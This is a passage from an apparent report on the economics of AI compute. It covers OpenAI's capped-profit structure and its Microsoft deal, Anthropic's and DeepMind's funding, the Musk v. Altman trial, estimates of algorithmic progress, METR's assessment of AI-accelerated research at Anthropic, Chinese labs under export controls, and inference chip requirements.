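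An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If it came to $800 million, they would keep all of it.

The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payments to investors. Investors and employees had to agree in writing that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its mission, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Altman later told Musk that the structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

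OpenAI said at the time that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, AI supercomputers and talented people, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. Brockman had told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people to competitors almost entirely over pay. A charity has no shares to offer employees, so the new company helped OpenAI recruit as well as pay for hardware.

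No ordinary success would have brought investors' returns to the limit of 100 times their investment, so the nonprofit's main protection was its control of the board. In 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and holds shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

### What Microsoft paid and what it received

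In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Amy Hood, its finance chief, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Scott had been sceptical eighteen months earlier. Now, according to a memo in court records reported by GeekWire, he warned that Google had pulled ahead by using its own AI infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer that would push the system at very large scale. OpenAI's demand for compute, which had put Microsoft off in 2018, was now one reason to invest.

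Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in July. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft put the $1 billion into OpenAI LP, that the two agreed to develop supercomputing technology together, and that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology. OpenAI also made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and agreed to move its services to Azure. OpenAI said that building a product was the obvious way to pay for computing but would change its focus, so it would license some of its pre-AGI technology instead. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

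OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. After that, Altman testified, "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and for the models the public was using, according to the journalist Elizabeth Lopatto, who reported from the courtroom. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more, bringing its total to about $13 billion. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and developer services.

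The announcements did not divide either investment into cash and cloud credit. Semafor, a news site, reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that a significant part of the deal was cloud computing, not cash. For computing, the difference mattered little because OpenAI had to buy its cloud services from Microsoft anyway. Whether OpenAI paid for Azure with Microsoft's cash or with credit, Microsoft bore the cost of running the machines, and any cash OpenAI spent there came back to Microsoft as revenue. OpenAI still needed cash to pay its staff, but the exclusivity agreement prevented it from using cash to rent from another cloud company.

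By 2022 Microsoft, too, was uneasy about its partnership with OpenAI. Nadella wrote to colleagues that the company "will lose 4 bil next year!!!" on it and insisted on OpenAI's know-how in return. He wrote that spending that much without "control of destiny" made no sense. In early 2023 Microsoft's planners were aiming for a return of $92 billion, about seven times the money invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nadella also urged Altman to start charging for ChatGPT, telling him that "sooner is best". By March 2025, Microsoft had made $9.5 billion in sales from OpenAI, partly through an agreement that gave it 20% of OpenAI's revenue, WIRED reported. The two companies have since removed the limits on Microsoft's returns and ended its exclusive rights, according to GeekWire.

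OpenAI got its computers in exchange for giving Microsoft a say in when and how OpenAI made money. The founders did not discuss that trade in their published emails from 2017. They argued at length about whether Musk would control the company, and much less about what a supplier might ask for.

### Anthropic's case to investors

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, so they had no charity to convert. Anthropic raised $124 million that year and $580 million in 2022, together more than all the donations OpenAI had received.

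In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the presentation Anthropic was using to raise more money. The company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which it expected to cost about $1 billion over 18 months. Training would take on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 30 times as much as GPT-3 had taken. Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

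A scaling law could help to predict the new model's loss, but it doesn't imply that a rival with the same money couldn't build an equally good model a year later. A permanent lead would need another advantage, such as models that speed up research on their successors. The claim also suited a company trying to raise a very large sum quickly. Musk founded xAI that same year, and by the end of 2025 it had one of the five largest computing fleets in the United States, so a late start did not prevent it from at least getting the compute.

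Anthropic's second argument for working at this scale was that many safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so a lab that wanted to study them had to build or get access to such models. That made compute part of the safety mission, as it had been for OpenAI.

The money came largely from companies that sold compute. The table sets Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon beside OpenAI's with Microsoft.

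| Deal | Amount | What the cloud company received |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, July 2019 | $1 billion | Capped share of profits, exclusive cloud contract, preferred partner for commercialisation |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, January 2023 | Reported $10 billion | Capped share of profits, all of OpenAI's computing on Azure |
| Google and Anthropic, early 2023 | Reported $300 million | About 10% of the company, preferred cloud provider |
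| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2023 | Up to $4 billion, with $1.25 billion at first | Minority stake, primary cloud provider, Anthropic to use Amazon's chips |
| Google and Anthropic, October 2023 | Up to $2 billion, with $500 million at first | A further stake |

Anthropic gave up less than OpenAI had. Amazon became its main cloud provider but not its only one, and a month later Google agreed to invest more. Anthropic could use one supplier's offer to seek better terms from the other, while OpenAI had only Microsoft. However, Anthropic did agree to train its models on Amazon's own chips, which few other labs had tried at that scale.

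### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, so it had an owner to pay for its computing before OpenAI existed. Google already had data centres, soon had its own TPUs, and covered DeepMind's losses. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

Even as part of Google, DeepMind had limited compute. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that he had heard DeepMind allotted 50 GPUs to each researcher, had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for its Go-playing program AlphaGo, and found its quotas used up whenever Brain ran large jobs. This is gossip from a competitor, though he was well connected and had worked at Brain.

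DeepMind's leaders also wanted more independence. They spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported. In 2023, when ChatGPT was threatening its search business, Google merged DeepMind with Brain. DeepMind never had to persuade investors with a forecast of what compute would bring, but Google could reorganise it at will.

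### The dispute over motive

Musk's lawyers told the jury that OpenAI's founders wanted to get rich and used the need for capital as a respectable reason to turn a charity into a business. His lead counsel, Steven Molo, argued that they "stole a charity" and enriched themselves with Microsoft's money, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

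In 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported. That autumn he and Sutskever proposed a company in which they would each own 11% and Musk would own a bare majority, according to Local News Matters. Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk.

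In a September 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They were explaining why they hadn't objected sooner to Musk's demand for control. The email shows that money had influenced them, but also that they were willing to risk the deal that offered it.

OpenAI's founders reply that everyone involved, including Musk, believed the project needed billions and a for-profit company to raise them. Musk's emails support this. OpenAI also points out that Brockman, in his journal, ranked a well-funded nonprofit second to a for-profit with suitable controls, and that the founders tried raising money as a nonprofit before giving up on it. In 2022 Musk texted Altman that Microsoft's plans to invest more looked like "a bait and switch". According to Wang (2026), in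 *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman answered "I agree this feels bad" and reminded Musk that he had turned down shares. Altman added that the founders had seen no alternative, given how much capital they needed.

Sutskever told the court, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." This was some of the best testimony for OpenAI, since he had little reason to help Altman. He had helped to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023 and later left to start a competitor. But he still has a financial interest in OpenAI, with a stake worth about $7 billion.

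The verdict leaves the question of motive open. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, an advisory jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury never decided whether the founders had broken a promise, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

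The documents show that OpenAI's founders privately expected a huge hardware bill well before they had a for-profit company to defend, which suggests that the belief was sincere. Sutskever argued for more GPUs in June 2017, a month before the talks about OpenAI's structure began, and Musk agreed when he had nothing to gain from it. Microsoft's refusals in 2018 also make it unlikely that a charity could have got the hardware through discounts. When some of OpenAI's researchers left to start Anthropic, they too chose a for-profit company.

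But the founders could have sincerely believed that the lab needed money and also wanted some of it for themselves, and no email can show how much each motive mattered. The documents also can't show that the founders needed these particular terms. Investors might have accepted returns limited to 20 times their money, and Microsoft might have accepted a shorter period of exclusivity.

The argument from compute also depends on the assumption that OpenAI had to keep up with Google. A charity that only studied smaller models or tested other companies' systems could have run on donations for years. Brockman came close to saying so in January 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and must not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". But in the same email he proposed custom AI chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900.

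## How far better methods can replace compute

Sutskever told Musk in early 2016 that AI needed ideas more than computers, an objection that still applies to the labs' spending. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with much less compute. If they find these methods fast enough, a lab with better ideas and modest hardware could match a rival that has spent tens of billions of dollars on chips.

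### Measuring the saving

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a saving in training compute. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train last year and this year's methods can produce an equally capable one with half of that, the methods have become twice as efficient. A lab can also keep its budget the same and get the model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. That larger number is the run's effective compute:

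effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

A lab that triples its training compute while its methods become six times as efficient gets 18 times as much effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the methods account for 62% of that growth and the extra hardware for 38%.

To measure real progress this way, researchers have to know when two models are equally capable, and tests go out of date too fast for a simple comparison. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both fail a test of research mathematics, and two recent models would both pass a test written for GPT-2. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty:

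score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%. The two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

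The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues then used data on training compute to estimate how much of the rise came from larger runs and how much from better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after that.

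An earlier study led by Ho found a saving of only about threefold a year, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and focused on pre-training. The newer estimate also includes gains from post-training. Both estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name.

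Estimates are much higher for catching up to a capability another lab has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the least compute any model had needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor would look like a huge improvement.

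The objection weakens the 60-fold figure as a measure of how fast the best methods improve, but the figure still matters commercially. A follower knows the goal is reachable, can read what others have published, and can train on a stronger model's answers. So the first lab to reach a capability may pay many times what the next one pays, and may have only a year or so to earn back the difference.

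### Methods that work better at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, showed that part of the gain researchers credit to methods appears only in large training runs. The earlier study by Ho implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. Those innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain, and counting innovations from other published work brought the total to less than 100-fold.

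Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so its advantage grows as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that growth to the size of frontier models and could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. Methods for training small models had improved far more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

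*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on this work, adds one other large gain, from the switch in 2022 to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. This switch corrected a mistake, so labs cannot repeat the gain.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this affects measured efficiency gains. Suppose a lab trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵, and that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model. The lab would report that its methods had become 3.3 times as efficient. Now suppose it tests the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result. The gain measured at the 2025 scale is then 2.5-fold.

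Davidson asked whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, and concluded that the correction for growth in compute is probably small if labs measure their progress every few months. Gundlach's results show that the correction is enormous over a decade. So better methods have partly been a way of making good use of more compute, and the labs with the largest training runs have gained the most from them.

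### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. These figures seem to weaken the case for compute, though Kaplan also called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

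Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and author of the scaling laws, said that some of the models had used considerably less than 10²⁶. His figure includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public information, pointed out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

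Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but the disclosure also supports stricter regulation of Anthropic itself. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says McCandlish wants to lower the threshold at which safety rules apply from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP and expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

Kaplan also gave examples of models that improved without better pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pre-training loss, but reinforcement learning raised their scores from 130 to 133 and then 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks.

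A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small compared with Anthropic's computing capacity. If an H100 achieves a quarter of its peak speed, the run takes about 2.3 million chip-days with 8-bit numbers, or about 4.7 million with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes half as fast. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was 1.19 million H100-equivalents, so the whole fleet could have done the run's arithmetic in two to four days. No lab could use all its chips for one run, because they are of several kinds and spread across many sites. Even so, the final training runs for most of that year's models could have used only a small part of Anthropic's compute.

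Kaplan's statements are consistent once the compute used to find better methods is counted. Suppose a lab could train a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP using its existing methods. It first uses 5 × 10²⁶ on experiments, finds methods that are six times as efficient, and then trains the model with 10²⁶. Outsiders who see only the final run will think the lab needed one-sixth of the compute, although it used the full 6 × 10²⁶. The lab saves compute on its next model, because it already has the better methods.

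Better methods can account for most of the improvement in AI models, but the compute available for research limits how quickly companies find those methods. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 training runs to work out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute for experiments helped to keep GPT-5 small.

### A formula for research

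How much a lab would gain from more chips, and how much from more researchers, depends on how the two combine. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research has suggested a simple rule, which others have used to interpret the evidence from Anthropic:

pace of research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast researchers work, including with help from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold increase as equivalent to every technical employee working four hours for each hour that passes. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because people have to coordinate and some tasks must be done in order.

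The exponents add up to 1, so a lab that doubles both inputs doubles its pace. Changing one input at a time achieves less:

| Labour | Research compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.52 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 2 |

Under this rule, neither input is ever a hard limit. Extra people always help, though each adds less than the last, whereas in the imaginary lab where every experiment needed one researcher and 100 accelerators, they added nothing once all the chips were in use. A lab with ten times the labour and the same research compute would progress about 3.5 times as fast.

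Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, applied the rule to a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the same kind of formula gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

so AI makes a researcher almost three times as productive. Putting that into Greenblatt's rule gives

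2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

Eight times as much code therefore produces less than twice the progress, if the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa doubts that it is quite as useful, because AI may write longer code for the same job, and people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write. His central estimate for the researcher's gain is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

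Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year, which by the same rule would make research about 1.6 times as fast even if researchers became no more productive. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs some growth in its inputs just to keep progressing at the same rate, and these figures don't account for that.

### The dispute over Anthropic's speed-up

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.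 It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The 80% is a judgement that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

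If METR is right about the cause, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the doubling in overall progress to estimate how much. Training compute grew no faster than before, so methods had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to produce that doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, gave labour and research compute equal exponents of 0.5, which means labour had to rise by the square of the increase, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raised this to about tenfold to allow for ideas getting harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of this. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

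These calculations assume that research compute did not rise along with researchers' productivity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it almost certainly did. When AI lets researchers write experiments faster, each of them can use more chips, so a sensible lab gives them more. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the lab also doubles its research compute, Greenblatt's rule gives

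2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

The pace doubles, and on a logarithmic scale AI accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI itself and 36% for extra research compute. The other 20% comes from other sources.

It also changes what the doubling implies about AI. If research compute grew by the same factor as labour, Cotra's equal exponents would require only a two- to threefold gain in labour for methods to improve two to three times as fast. That is much less than fourfold to ninefold, and closer to Kwa's estimate from the code.

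METR's report does not rule this out. The evaluators excluded faster growth in *training* compute as an explanation, but a lab can expand its experiments without making its final runs larger. Some of the staff they interviewed supported Tadepalli's view. One researcher said that people were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

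Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic can get more research compute at a constant cost. In practice, it has to buy the chips or take them from customers and from training. If extra compute became sharply more expensive, the lab would add less of it and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that METR's 80% would hold if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He thinks METR may simply have credited AI with the extra compute too, on the grounds that nobody would have used it otherwise. In that case, he and METR would disagree only about how to label what happened.

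Anthropic's records of its research compute could settle much of this. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows that total spending has grown very fast. But Anthropic's research compute was presumably also growing before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the earlier pace of progress. Compute can explain the acceleration only if research compute grew faster than before or each additional chip became more useful. Tadepalli infers that research compute did grow faster, based on what a well-run lab would do, but has no internal figures to confirm it.

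Perhaps neither AI assistance nor compute was the main cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar speedup until late 2025, and it was about the same size. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. METR itself thought factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest.

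### Can researchers stand in for chips?

Greenblatt's rule assumes that labour can replace compute to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. The elasticity is 1 in Greenblatt's rule. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like the researcher and the 100 accelerators. Above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

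Small differences below 1 matter a great deal if AI makes labour very cheap. A more general version of the rule, with equal weights for labour L and research compute C, is

pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value of −0.2 for ρ, which gives an elasticity of 0.83. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero and the pace approaches

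(½)^(−5) = 32

Without more chips, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would then speed up progress by at most about thirtyfold, whereas under Greenblatt's rule the speedup would have no limit.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and examined how the labs' mix of compute and researchers changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, which means researchers could easily replace chips. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of the best current models, the estimated elasticity was about zero.

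The results differ because frontier models grew so fast that experiments at their size became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The right measure depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Gundlach's results suggest that they often can't, since an important method may show little benefit until the model is large. But labs do successfully use scaling laws fitted to small runs.

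The data can't distinguish between the two. They cover only four companies over eleven years, and the prices for compute and labor are doubtful. Labs have received much of their compute through partnerships rather than at market rates, and employees earn much of their pay in shares that have risen enormously in value. Confident claims about a software-only explosion or a hard compute ceiling therefore go beyond the evidence.

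### What would happen if compute grew more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out what would follow if compute were the only input that mattered for discovering methods in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

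Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve through experiments, which become less productive as the easy ideas run out. To keep methods improving at a steady rate, a lab must therefore keep increasing its experimental compute. After an adjustment period, the model gives

growth rate of methods = constant × growth rate of experimental compute

If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of total research compute. If the growth rate of compute fell by half, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. In this model, a compute slowdown delays progress both by making training runs smaller and by slowing the discovery of better methods.

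As a partial check, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Methods are nearly the same within each family, so differences in compute should explain differences in time horizon. The logarithms of compute and time horizon had a roughly straight-line relationship, as the model requires, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link from training compute to capability, but it doesn't test whether labour matters for discovering methods.

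OpenAI's own spending forecasts show compute growth slowing after about 2028. In a projection based on those forecasts, agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

These dates depend on leaving out labour, and that assumption looks less safe after METR's visit to Anthropic. If AI supplies rapidly growing research labour, and labour can replace compute even moderately well, methods can improve faster even if compute growth stays the same or slows. But if Tadepalli is right about the extra research compute, the simple model is less wrong than METR's 80% figure would suggest.

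### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Chinese labs have many capable researchers but less hardware than their American competitors, so their results are a rough test of how far better methods can replace compute.

The best-known result came from DeepSeek, a lab owned by a Chinese hedge fund. It trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

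V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion in total but uses 37 billion at a time, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth of the training compute of Llama 3 405B, which was released five months earlier, and beat it on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. This is good evidence that better methods can replace a large amount of training compute.

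The $5.6 million figure is much weaker evidence that a lab can do without compute, because it covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on the model's design, methods and data, which are what make the final run efficient. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. Many commentators nonetheless compared the figure with American labs' entire budgets.

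DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought that the company still needed advanced chips despite gains in efficiency. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that the company's difficulty was the ban on those chips, never money. He estimated that the best Chinese methods were about half as efficient as the best foreign ones, and that Chinese labs got about half as much out of their data, so they needed roughly four times the compute for the same result. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at no more than 20%.

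Chinese executives have reasons to stress the chip shortage, because it excuses their companies for lagging and strengthens their case for more chips. But Liang still named chips as his lab's main limit after showing that it could work with less computing power.

By late 2026, Chinese labs were close behind on public benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model (one whose parameters anyone can download), was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model was about six months behind. The gap can be wider for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

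Greenblatt's rule makes a gap this small look surprising. Suppose a Chinese lab has equally good researchers but one-fifth of the research compute, which is the ratio between China's and America's shares in the 2025 supercomputer dataset. Its pace of discovery would be

0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48

or about half that of its American competitor. A lab that relied entirely on its own discoveries would fall further behind every year. Chinese labs have probably avoided this partly by catching up, which takes far less compute than leading. They also publish many of their methods, so they learn from one another as well as from American work.

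The test has other flaws. Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in other countries, and some have bought smuggled ones, so outsiders don't know exactly how much compute they use. The comparison also includes only publicly available models. Anthropic's unreleased models were a large part of METR's evidence that the company's progress had sped up, so the best Chinese model is probably more than three months behind the best American one.

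## Compute for customers: shortages, rationing and revenue

Better methods reduce the computing power each answer needs, but they also produce models that people use more. Since 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic have run short of computing capacity to serve customers, and OpenAI has told investors that its revenue rises in step with its compute.

### From users to chips

A rough estimate of the chips a service needs takes one line:

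chips = users × tokens per user per second ÷ tokens per second per chip

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the last of these quantities for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, of which about 3.4 million existed at the end of 2025. It assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters.

The chips handle a request in two stages. First they process the whole input at once, which is mostly arithmetic, and store intermediate results in a cache. Then they write the answer one token at a time. For each new token they read the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes in this case, so speed depends mainly on how fast they can move data. A rack of 72 chips can serve hundreds of users with a single reading of the parameters. But it must also read each user's cache, which grows with the text, from about 280 megabytes at 8,500 tokens to roughly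 4 gigabytes at 128,000. Long requests therefore leave much less room for other users.

| Type of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output per second, all chips | Output per second, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 |
| Coding agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 |
| Long agent session | 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 150 |

Epoch AI adjusted these totals to match 111 benchmark runs, in which the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. With 16 times as much input, a chip produces about one-fortieth as much output.

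Agents need more computing power than chatbots because they write far more and work with longer inputs. If a million people each ask a chatbot ten questions a day and get 1,000 tokens in reply each time, they need about 116,000 tokens a second, which 20 chips could supply at the rate for general use. If a million engineers each have agents that write a million tokens a day for them, they need about 6,500 chips at the rate for coding agents, and nearly 80,000 at the rate for long sessions. Epoch AI's estimate for the average Meta employee is also about a million tokens written a day, based on the 60 trillion tokens that the company's 85,000 staff used in one month.

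A real service needs many more chips than this. Demand varies over the day, and Epoch AI thinks leading closed models such as GPT-5.5 are much larger than Kimi K2.6. But the ratio between the two groups explains why labs that had planned for chatbots ran short of chips when their customers switched to agents.

An agent's input is long because the agent calls the model again at every step and includes the history of its work each time. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens of input in total. Keeping the cache between steps avoids most of the repeated arithmetic but ties up memory while the agent works.

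### What a lab can do when it runs short

A lab can't add a data centre the week demand rises, so it has to reduce or delay use of the chips it has. The simplest way is to limit how much each customer may use. A limit that applies only during busy hours moves some work to times when chips would otherwise be idle.

A lab can also serve everyone more slowly by putting more users in each batch, which produces more tokens in total, up to a point. It can save tokens in a way that is harder to notice by having the model reason less before it answers, though the answers may get worse. Or it can send simple requests to a smaller model, hold back a new model that is expensive to run, or close a product.

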